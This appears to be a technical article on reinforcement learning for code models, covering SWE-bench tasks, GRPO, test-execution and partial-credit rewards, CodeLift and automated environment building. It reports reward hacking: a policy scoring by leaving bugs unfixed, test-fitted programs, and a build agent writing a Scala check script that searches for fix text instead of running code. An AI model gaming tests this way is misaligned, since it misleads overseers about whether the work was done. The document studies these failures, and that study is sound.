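# Reinforcement learning for code models with test-execution rewards and reference-patch similarity rewards

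## How a code model learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For language models that write software, the task is usually a bug report or feature request from a real project. The attempt ends in a patch, a set of edits to the project's code written as a diff, which lists the lines to remove and add. The score, called the reward, is a single number, which is a poor fit for software because a patch can work and still be insecure, slow or unreadable. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers and found that training systems typically optimise only part of what developers want. For bug fixing, that part is mostly correctness, which trainers estimate either by running the project's tests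 on the patch or by comparing the patch with the one a human developer wrote.

### One task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the format that later task collections follow. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept a pull request if the project had merged it, if it resolved an issue that someone had filed, and if it also changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, each with the same parts:

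- The issue, a text of 195 words on average.
- A snapshot of the repository from before the fix, on average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code without the tests.
- The reference patch, meaning the human fix that the project merged. It averages 32.8 changed lines in 1.7 files. Papers also call it the gold, oracle or ground-truth patch.
- Fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the snapshot and pass once the reference patch is in place. Every task has at least one, and 40% have two or more.
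- Pass-to-pass tests, which pass before the fix and must still pass after it. They guard the features that already worked, and the median task has 51 of them.

The model sees the issue and the snapshot, but not the reference patch or the tests used to grade its patch. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes this restriction in its definition of a training task. When the model has finished, a grading program applies the model's patch to a copy of the snapshot and runs both sets of tests.

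One SWE-bench task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. According to the issue, Sphinx formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when the setting `napoleon_use_param` is on. The reference patch makes the responsible function check the setting first and then do what a neighbouring function already does for ordinary parameters. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues had trained for such tasks, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. This presumably fixes the case in the issue, but one of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and checks the output, so the patch failed and the task counted as unresolved.

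Researchers mostly report progress as a resolve rate, the share of benchmark tasks whose tests all pass after the model's patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released after professional developers had vetted them. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports three annotations per task. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) presents a harder alternative with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Many of the tasks need large changes across several files.

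SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro now have little use left as measures of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes Verified as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks in training, and recommends Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on a revised public set of 642 Pro tasks, which repairs or drops tasks with faulty tests or instructions. The benchmarks still work for comparing training methods on smaller models, which is how most research on rewards uses them.

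### From a reward to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and drawing from those probabilities can give a different answer each time. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, ending in a patch.

The basic update rule is REINFORCE, from 1992. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, write it as an average over rollouts of

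$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{rollout})$$

where $R$ is the rollout's reward, $b$ is a baseline, and the gradient term is the direction in which to move the model's weights $\theta$ to make that rollout more probable. If the reward beats the baseline, the update makes the rollout more likely. If the reward falls short, the update makes it less likely.

So the choice of baseline matters a lot. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative for mathematics problems, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and it has since become common for code. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same task and uses the group's own average as the baseline. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

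$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities, and it penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model.

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the Sphinx task and two of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failing one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two passes pull up as hard in total as the six failures push down. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gets +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

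With a pass rate of $p$, the advantage of a pass works out to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and that of a failure to $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the rarer outcome always gets the larger weight:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Std | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
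| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight rewards are equal, so every $r_i - \text{mean}(r)$ is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations put a small floor under the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing about the task from the group, whether all eight patches were perfect or all eight were hopeless.

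All the rollouts in a group often receive the same reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training collection, with eight rollouts per task. In their runs on the original tasks, only 61.6% of groups had mixed rewards. Every rollout failed in 20.7% of groups and every rollout passed in about 18%, even though they had already excluded tasks that the untrained model always solved.

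The usual remedy is to leave such groups out of the updates. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until it has a full batch of tasks with mixed outcomes. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets aside tasks that the model failed in all 16 attempts, and brings them back once its success rate on the rest has passed a threshold.

The formula also discards the scale of reward differences, which matters for rewards other than pass or fail. If two rollouts score 0.52 and six score 0.50, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if two had passed and six had failed. A graded reward therefore almost never produces a dead group. But GRPO also updates the model as strongly for a difference of 0.02 as for the difference between a working patch and a broken one, whether or not the 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality.

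### Why not just train on the reference patch?

Because the dataset already contains a correct answer to every task, the model can also be trained to write that answer, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The trainer shows the model the issue and the code, and raises the probability of each successive token of the human patch. Jimenez and colleagues trained SWE-Llama this way on 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, says that fine-tuning teaches form, while reinforcement learning against a program such as a unit test teaches judgment.

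Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with test rewards differ mainly in what counts as a good answer. There are usually many ways to fix a bug. Fine-tuning raises the probability of one target text, which takes probability away from everything else, including equally correct fixes. A reward from tests gives full credit to any patch that passes.

A merged patch records what the developer changed but not how they found the fault, so a trainer who wants the model to reason before it edits needs another source for the reasoning. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) compared their reinforcement-learned model with a fine-tuned one. To build the fine-tuned model's training data, they had a language model generate chains of reasoning for the same pull requests, filtered the results using the reference patches, and mixed in other data. The reinforcement learning needed only the pull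 requests, because the policy produced its own reasoning and the reward was based on the final patch.

A student model can also learn to reason by imitating the complete working sessions of a stronger teacher model. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) calls this the dominant method for open software agents, but notes that the student learns to copy every step the trainer keeps, including the teacher's unjustified steps and pointless loops.

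If the policy never passes, it learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward, as the top row of the table shows. Fine-tuning supplies a target on every task, which is a good reason to fine-tune before using reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues followed this order, first fine-tuning their model on another model's reasoning.

### Fixed pipelines and agents

A language model only produces text, so it needs a program, called a scaffold, to supply files and apply edits. There are two broad scaffold designs.

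In a fixed pipeline, the program decides the steps. Agentless, a well-known example, has the model locate the faulty files, write a repair, and then write tests, each in a separate exchange. Wei and colleagues trained only the repair step. Their prompt contains the issue and the full text of several files, and the model reasons before writing its edits as search-and-replace pairs. Some of the files need no change. They were included because in earlier experiments, where the prompt contained only files that needed changes, the model learned to edit every file it was given. Wei and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per task.

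In an agentic scaffold such as SWE-agent or OpenHands, the model determines which steps to take and when to stop. It starts with the issue and a set of tools, and it can search the repository, open files, run commands, make an edit, check the result and try again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues allowed up to 80 tool calls per rollout.

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between pipelines and agents. Pipelines are stable and easy to train one step at a time, but they work poorly on problems that need several rounds of changes. Agents are more adaptable but harder to train, because a rollout can run to tens or hundreds of steps and the reward often arrives only at the end. GRPO does not distinguish the steps that helped from those that didn't. If a rollout passes after ten useless commands, those commands get the same positive advantage as the edit that fixed the bug.

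The choice of scaffold also affects how much work it takes to compute a reward. An agent that runs commands already needs a working installation of the project, usually in a container (an isolated environment with the project's software in place), so running the tests there at the end adds comparatively little work. A pipeline rollout of the kind Wei and colleagues used only takes in and produces text, so running the tests may be the only reason to install the project.

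### Two rewards

To compute the test reward, the trainer applies the policy's patch and runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. In the simplest form, the reward is 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The similarity reward, which Wei and colleagues brought to repository tasks, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the text of the policy's patch matches the text of the reference patch. For the related judged-equivalence reward, a language model judges whether the two patches do the same thing. The similarity and judged-equivalence rewards are both execution-free, meaning that the trainer can compute them without running any code, and both use the reference patch as the standard of comparison. For the test reward, the people who built the dataset used the reference patch to check that the tests can be passed, but during training any patch that passes them earns the same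 reward.

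## Rewarding patches by running tests

The all-or-nothing test reward for a repository task is the product of the individual test results. Write $o_t(s) = 1$ if test $t$ passes on the patched repository $s$, and $o_t(s) = 0$ if it fails. With $m$ fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests in total,

$$R(s) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} o_t(s)$$

One failed test makes the product 0. SWE-Llama's patch for the Sphinx task would therefore receive a reward of 0, the same as a patch that deleted the file, even if it fixed the case in the issue.

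### Computing the reward

The computation has four steps:

1. Extract the diff. When the rollout ends, the training program compares the repository with the original snapshot and saves the differences as a patch.
2. Apply the diff to a clean container. The agent may have installed packages or left scripts lying around in its own container, and the patch has to work without them. If the diff does not apply, the reward is 0.
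3. Run the tests. The program copies in the official test files, overwriting any that the model edited, and runs the listed tests under a time limit.
4. Return the result. The program reads the outcome of each listed test from the log and returns 1 if all of them passed. A test with no outcome, for example because the run crashed, counts as failed.

Some trainers skip the second step and run the tests in the container where the agent worked. This saves time, but leftovers from the rollout can change the test results.

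An agent that can run commands might search for the hidden tests, so the trainer must keep them out of reach. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the extra tests and grading scripts outside the agent's container. They also cut off network access and replaced the project's Git history with a single commit so the agent could not look up the real fix.

The reward also depends on having tests that a correct answer can pass. When Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model for programming contests, they kept a problem only if its official solution passed all of its tests. They had found that flawed or missing tests in public datasets gave misleading rewards and destabilised training. Some tests are also flaky, meaning they can pass or fail on the same code, and *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*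 (2025) lists them as a source of noise.

### From short programs to repositories

The first systems of this kind trained models on short, self-contained programs, and their rewards had more than two levels. *CodeRL* (2022) gave +1.0 to a program that passed all its unit tests, −0.3 to one that ran but failed a test, −0.6 to one that crashed and −1.0 to one that did not compile. With these intermediate levels, a model that rarely solved a problem could still learn to write code that runs.

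In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) kept these four levels for their system PPOCoder, but judged them too sparse on their own and added two scores for similarity to a reference program. One is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees (nested pieces of its grammatical structure) that also occur in the model's program, and the other compares how data flows between variables. PPOCoder therefore combined test results with similarity to a reference two years before similarity rewards were first used on repository tasks.

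Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, changed where the penalty falls. If a program crashed because of an undefined name, they penalised only the tokens on the offending line. For a timeout or runaway recursion, where no single line is clearly at fault, they penalised the whole program. They also introduced an early form of partial credit:

$$R = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}}$$

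RLTF's reward ranges from −0.3 for a program that fails every test to 1 for a program that passes every test. RLTF kept generating new programs with the current model during training, whereas CodeRL learned from programs collected in advance.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied test rewards to an agent working on whole repositories. The agent earned 1 if its patch passed a selected sample of the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The official SWE-bench evaluation allows 30 minutes, so a correct patch whose tests run slowly could fail in training but pass at evaluation. A patch could also earn 1 despite breaking a test that was left out of the sample.

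DeepSWE started from Qwen3-32B, an open model, and used only reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on another model's solutions beforehand. The tasks were about 4,500 issues from R2E-Gym, a collection of real projects with working test environments. Each update used 64 tasks with eight rollouts each, so 512 containers ran at once, and training took six days on 64 H100 GPUs. After 200 updates, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%.

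The team excluded from the update any rollout that ran out of time, steps or context before the agent submitted an answer, even if the code at that point passed the tests. An agent can find a correct patch by chance in its first ten steps and then edit random files, and a reward of 1 would reinforce the random edits as well. In an experiment with a smaller model, this filter prevented or delayed a collapse in training. Together AI also tried two other task collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, and saw little improvement, often because no rollout in a group solved the task.

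### Two current recipes

NVIDIA trains its Nemotron-Cascade models with reinforcement learning one domain at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a stage on contest problems, where the reward is 1 only if the program passes every test. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a stage in which an agent works on repositories in the OpenHands scaffold and is rewarded based on test results.

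| | Nemotron-Cascade, contest stage | Nemotron-Cascade 2, agentic stage |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 or 14 billion parameters | 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active for each token |
| Tasks | 9,800 contest problems | issues from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym |
| Tasks per update | 128 | 16 |
| Rollouts per task | 8 | 64 |
| Length limit | 44,000 to 48,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens and 200 turns |
| Tasks removed as too easy | those a 7-billion-parameter model solved in 8 of 8 attempts | those an intermediate version of the model solved in 16 of 16 |
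| Tasks removed as too hard | those DeepSeek-R1-0528 failed in 8 of 8 attempts | a random 90% of those the intermediate version failed in 16 of 16 |

Both stages use 1,024 rollouts per update but divide them into groups of very different sizes. A larger group is more likely to catch a rare success. If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, a group of eight contains at least one pass with probability $1 - 0.98^8 \approx 15\%$, and a group of 64 with probability $1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%$. Some of the tasks that looked unsolvable are also worth keeping, because a task with a 2% success rate fails 16 times in a row about 72% of the time. Zero passes in 16 attempts therefore does not show that the policy can't learn from a task.

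Wang and colleagues also tried a third reward level, −1, for responses that switched languages in the middle of their reasoning. They used this penalty in mathematics training, but in contest training it hurt coding performance, so they replaced it with 0. They suspect that the −1 misleads training when every program in a group is wrong. With seven ordinary failures at 0 and one language-mixing failure at −1, the mean is −0.125, and each of the seven wrong programs gets an advantage of about +0.38. With 0 for both kinds of failure, the group has no effect. CodeRL's four-level reward would cause a similar problem under GRPO, because in a group with no correct program it would favor programs that fail their tests over programs that crash.

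The contest stage raised three models' scores on LiveCodeBench v5, a benchmark of contest problems, by 2.8 to 4.7 points. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified changed by +0.8, +1.0 and −0.1 points. Training on contest problems evidently transfers only weakly to repository tasks, at least in the fixed pipeline Wang and colleagues used for that evaluation.

Yang and colleagues describe the settings for the agentic stage but don't give scores from before and after it, so it is hard to tell how much the stage contributed. The finished model resolves 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

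### The argument over partial credit

Filtering tasks and enlarging groups both reduce the number of groups in which every patch fails. An all-or-nothing reward gives every patch in such a group the same score, even if one came close to passing and another broke the whole project. The obvious fix is to reward the pass rate, the share of tests a patch passes. A patch that passes eight tests out of ten would get 0.8, and groups in which no patch passes every test could still produce an update.

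Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested this on contest problems. They trained on 3,521 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and 768 updates, and varied only the reward between runs. They used both GRPO and RLOO, a variant that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts and does not divide by the standard deviation. Below, pass@1 is the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt, and pass@16 is the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

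| Starting model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

Partial credit sped up early learning in the first configuration, but the advantage faded. By the end, pass@1 was about equal in three of the four comparisons, and pass@16 was lower with partial credit in all four. Partial credit also didn't help the model solve problems that it couldn't solve with the all-or-nothing reward. In the first configuration, 97% of the training problems were either solvable by both trained models or by neither. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did starting with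 partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing after 256 updates.

The pass rate did provide the intended extra signal. Among groups whose rewards varied, 77.5% contained three or more different values. Li and colleagues attribute the problem to the direction of the updates. A program can pass most tests with an approach that will never pass all of them, and a nearly correct program can fail most tests because of one small mistake. In a group without a full success, the updates from partial successes therefore pull the policy in different directions and tend to cancel out.

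In repositories the pass rate is worse still, because most of the tests check features that already work. Xu and colleagues describe a task from aiohttp, a Python web library, where the issue asks the library to reject a certain encoding for an old version of the HTTP protocol. The original code already passes 65 of the 66 tests. One agent added the right version check but forgot to import a name that the check uses, which left 63 tests passing. It then added the import and passed all 66. The pass rates are:

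- 0.985 for changing nothing
- 0.955 for a patch that is one import away from correct
- 1.000 for the complete fix

So the almost-finished patch scores lower than no patch at all, and the complete fix earns only 0.015 more than doing nothing.

The number of tests per feature also distorts the pass rate. One feature may have a hundred tests and another only one, so a patch can gain more from implementing the first than from implementing several features with few tests each. Most tests are also easy for the current policy. In the R2E-Gym data that Xu and colleagues examined, nearly all sampled patches passed most of the tests, so those tests make up a large share of the score but do little to distinguish better patches from worse ones.

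### Regrouping and reweighting the tests

CodeLift keeps partial credit but changes how much each test counts. It takes the final patches from all rollouts of a task and records which tests each patch passes. Tests with identical results across all the patches form one test group. Patches with identical results across all the tests form one patch group, so eight rollouts may yield only four distinct patterns. For each test group $g$, CodeLift computes $d_g$, the fraction of patch groups that fail it, and turns these fractions into weights that add up to 1:

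$$w_g = \frac{d_g}{\sum_h d_h}$$

A patch's reward is the sum of the weights of the test groups it passes.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an issue from pandas, a data-analysis library. Accessing any of three internal classes should trigger a deprecation warning, the classes should disappear from a module's public namespace, and an existing function that builds data blocks must keep working. The warning has three tests, one per class, and the other two requirements have one test each. Four more tests pass on every patch. Patches A and B below are real, while C and D are invented to complete the calculation and chosen so that the weights match the published ones.

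| Tests | Number of tests | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Patch D | $d_g$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | 3 | pass | fail | fail | fail | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Module namespace | 1 | fail | pass | fail | fail | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Block construction | 1 | fail | pass | pass | fail | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Other tests | 4 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.44 | | |
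| CodeLift reward | | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0 | | |

The fractions $d_g$ add up to 2, so each weight is half of its $d_g$. Patch A has a higher pass rate than patch B because the one requirement it meets has three tests. CodeLift scores patch B higher because it meets two of the three requirements. The score of patch D, which meets none of them, drops from 0.44 to 0.

CodeLift recalculates the weights at every update. A test's weight falls to zero when all the patches pass it, and rises again if a later patch fails it. The scoring therefore shifts towards whatever the policy still gets wrong. This requires no extra test runs, because the trainer has to run these tests on the final patches anyway.

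The grouping depends on only eight rollouts, though, so two unrelated tests can fail on the same patches by chance and then share one weight as if they checked the same thing. A test that every patch fails gets a high weight but cannot help rank the final patches.

A second component of CodeLift assigns credit to steps within a rollout. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, CodeLift saves the current patch, and the trainer later scores the saved patches with the hidden tests and the same weights. In one NumPy task, an agent's early edit passed all eight tests, but the agent then rewrote the whole pattern it had just repaired, and five of the tests failed. If credit were based only on the final patch, every step would get an advantage of −0.52, including the successful repair. CodeLift gives the steps up to the repair +0.14 and the later ones −0.52. To score the saved patches, the trainer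 has to test an average of 2.35 extra patches per rollout.

Xu and colleagues compared the rewards by training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on 4,455 R2E-Gym tasks for 200 updates, with eight rollouts per task. They evaluated the results on SWE-bench Verified and on the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro:

| Reward | Verified, pass@1 | Pro (Python), pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.00 | 12.17 |
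| All-or-nothing | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Pass rate | collapsed, stopped at update 50 | not evaluated |
| Harmonic mean of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass rates | 34.45 | 16.92 |
| CodeLift, regrouping only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift, complete | 38.30 | 20.16 |

Rewarding the raw pass rate worked much worse here than on contest problems. The model stayed below its starting score for so long that it met the team's preset rule for stopping training. Rewarding the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of the two rates is low, prevented the collapse but ended up performing about the same as the all-or-nothing reward.

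The complete CodeLift method beat the all-or-nothing reward by 3.67 points on Verified and 3.62 on Pro. Regrouping the tests accounts for 1.20 points of the gain on Verified and 3.34 on Pro. The 1.20-point gain is weak evidence that regrouping helps, because Xu and colleagues trained each method once and the all-or-nothing model's score ranged from 30.4% to 35.0% in checks after update 180. Their confidence intervals cover variation between benchmark tasks but not between training runs. VeRPO, a method adapted from contest programming, weights tests by how often current patches pass them and also gives credit for intermediate patches. It scored 19.50 on Pro, close to CodeLift, so grouping tests by behaviour may matter less there than keeping the weights up to date.

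Results from a second setting, where the team trained Qwen3-Coder on a different task collection, give some support. Compared with the all-or-nothing reward, CodeLift raised the share of Verified tasks solved at least once in four attempts by 2.20 points with RLOO and 4.44 points with GRPO. Well-weighted partial credit probably helps somewhat, but how much is still uncertain.

### Do models exploit partial credit?

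Some developers avoid partial credit because they expect reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without accomplishing the intended task. DeepCoder's developers chose an all-or-nothing reward for this reason, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*. Yang and colleagues give the same reason for the strict reward in Nemotron-Cascade 2's contest stage. Both describe a precaution and do not report that a model hacked the reward. Li and colleagues warn that on contest problems, rewarding the pass rate can reinforce brute-force programs and programs fitted to the particular tests supplied.

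For repositories, the collapsed pass-rate run in the CodeLift experiments comes closest to a documented case. Under that reward, the average loss for patches that broke more tested behaviours than they fixed was 3.71 times the average gain for patches that fixed more than they broke, compared with 1.08 times under CodeLift. A patch that changed no test result could then score above its group's average because other patches had broken something. Shortly before the run stopped, 58.3% of the total positive advantage went to patches with the same pass rate as the original code.

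The policy was exploiting the reward by leaving the bug in place. An all-or-nothing reward prevents this, because every task has at least one fail-to-pass test and the unchanged code fails it. The model can still try to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

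## When running tests at scale is impractical

The main argument for execution-free rewards is that trainers cannot run tests on enough tasks. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues gave this reason for using an execution-free reward in the repository stage of Nemotron-Cascade. They wrote that managing large numbers of containers had limited earlier work to about 10,000 distinct tasks. Wei and colleagues ran no tests for SWE-RL, so they could draw on a pool of about 11 million pull requests.

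Several problems can make tests impractical. The project may not install, or it may have no test for the change. The tests may need too much time or hardware, or give different results on the same code. Some of these problems have become much smaller since 2025.

### Where the tasks are lost

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, built a large collection of executable tasks from GitHub and counted how many pull requests survived each step:

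| Requirement | Pull requests left | Kept from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | |
| Adds or changes tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Also resolves a linked issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| Repository meets activity thresholds | 583,809 | 72% |
| Project installs, and at least one test goes from failing to passing | 41,349 | 7% |
| Issue text is clear enough | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

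Only one pull request in 920 became a task, but not all of that loss is specific to test rewards. A similarity reward also needs a description of the problem, so many of the same pull requests would be unusable because they lack a linked issue or a clear description. The losses specific to execution are mainly the 71% of pull requests that touch no tests and the 93% that drop out when the pipeline tries to install the project and run the tests.

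Installation often fails. Badertdinov and colleagues gave a language model a shell and had it work out how to install each of 21,692 repositories. The model succeeded on its first attempt for only about 20% of them. Installations typically failed because of an incompatible compiler or language version, a missing system library, or a package that requires private credentials.

Many of these projects would probably install with more effort. In a separate trial on 103 tasks with known working setups, the best configuration succeeded 27.1% of the time in one attempt and 62.7% within ten. Badertdinov and colleagues made only one attempt per repository to save money, as each attempt cost about $0.09.

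Retrying helps less when tests are missing. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that builds projects in nine languages on Linux and Windows. Even after the agent had built a project and extracted the test results, only 19% to 67% of pull requests, depending on the language, had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. To check whether the agent was losing such tests, they ran it on established benchmark tasks known to have them, and it still found them for 91.5% of the tasks. Most of the other pull requests therefore probably had no test for the change.

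SWE-rebench V2 dropped only 970 tasks for unstable results, or 3% of those that reached this check. But three runs mostly catch tests that fail often. A test that fails at random in 5% of runs still has an 86% chance of passing three times in a row. If the policy then produces eight correct patches, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them fails, and GRPO penalises a lone failure heavily. Containers prevent another kind of instability by fixing the installed software versions, although a test that downloads a file can still break when that file changes.

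### Time and hardware

Contest programs need no project installation, but testing thousands of them still takes time. Testing the 1,024 programs from one update of Nemotron-Cascade's contest stage took 1,172 seconds. Wang and colleagues cut this to 416 seconds by running tests asynchronously, so that testing overlapped with other work. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues tested 2,048 programs per update in 427 seconds on 384 CPU cores, which is up to 46 core-hours per update, or 80 core-seconds per program.

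Repository tasks also require building and storing containers. SWE-rebench V2 required 583,809 container builds at an average of 2.71 minutes each, or about 26,400 hours of machine time. The finished containers for its 32,079 tasks take up 26 TiB, a little under 1 GiB each. Using a language model to work out the installation steps cost only about $1,900 in total. RepoLaunch costs more, about $1.70 per task, and timeouts and memory shortages are among its main causes of failure. Li and colleagues expect that most builds that failed for these reasons would succeed with more memory and a limit longer than 30 minutes per command.

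A trainer builds the test environments once but has to run tests in them at every update, so running them is a recurring cost. *Orchard* (2026), which presents an open framework for running agents in containers, reports a stress test in which 1,000 containers started, ran four commands each and shut down in 26 seconds. It also estimates that a container with two virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory costs $0.15 per hour on MegaFlow, a system for running many agents in parallel. At that price, DeepSWE's containers would have cost about $11,000 if they had all run throughout training. Its GPUs would have cost more than that at any price above $1.20 per GPU-hour.

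So the limit of about 10,000 tasks depended partly on resources. In July 2025, five months before Wang and colleagues described that limit, Alibaba's Qwen team announced that it had trained Qwen3-Coder with a system able to run 20,000 environments in parallel. The team called scaling up environments the key challenge of training agents, in a passage the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Qwen3-Coder*. The team had Alibaba's cloud service to run the environments on, but a small laboratory may still be unable to run 20,000 containers.

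### Building environments automatically

The number of executable tasks has also grown far beyond 10,000. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from 33.3 million pull requests and ended with 807,693 tasks, each with its own container and test script. That is about 80 times the earlier limit, but a fourteenth of SWE-RL's pool.

| | SWE-Universe | SWE-rebench V2 | RepoLaunch |
|---|---|---|---|
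| Pull requests at the start | 33.3 million | 29.5 million | 8,700 |
| Success rate | 75.9% of filtered pull requests | about 20% of repositories | 78% of builds |
| Finished tasks | 807,693 | 32,079 | 1,142 |

(The RepoLaunch counts leave out an older set of Python tasks.)

The success rates measure different things. SWE-rebench V2 makes one attempt on one version of a repository and reuses the result for all of that repository's tasks. RepoLaunch builds each task's version separately and generally counts a build as successful when most of the project's tests pass. In SWE-Universe, the agent has to produce a script that distinguishes the broken code from the fixed code, but it may take up to 100 turns and may write its own test.

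Chen and colleagues also trained a model for this work. On 320 pull requests from repositories outside its training data, it succeeded 78.4% of the time, about the same as the much more general Claude Opus 4.5. It did worst on C and C++ projects, where it succeeded 57.5% of the time.

Other developers have adopted these tools. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes using a pipeline based on RepoLaunch to build more than 10,000 environments in nine languages.

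The number of tasks a trainer needs is less clear. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) used reinforcement learning on only about 6,000 examples to raise a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. Chen and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-Universe tasks and raised its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, from about 32% to a peak of 42%. Neither experiment varied the number of tasks while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show how much a pool of 800,000 tasks adds. But the first result weakens the argument that test rewards need millions of tasks to be useful.

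### How a pipeline checks a task

SWE-Universe automates the before-and-after check that Jimenez and colleagues used to select SWE-bench tasks:

1. A language model splits the pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to the tests, and a fix patch, which contains the rest.
2. The pipeline applies the test patch to the old code. An agent installs the project and writes a script that runs the relevant tests and signals success or failure.
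3. The pipeline runs the script on the code without the fix, where it must fail, and again with the fix, where it must pass.
4. If either result is wrong, the agent gets the feedback and tries again.

Repeated attempts raised the success rate on a held-out set of pull requests from 82.6% to 94%.

An agent building an environment can game its success criterion by writing a script that fails before the fix and passes after it without testing anything. In one Scala task, the script searched the source files for certain text from the fix, so it would also pass a patch that contained the text but didn't work. Chen and colleagues have a language model inspect each script and reject those that don't run the code. The problem is fairly common. Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that separated the two versions for 85.0% of the 320 pull requests, but only 77.8% after the inspection.

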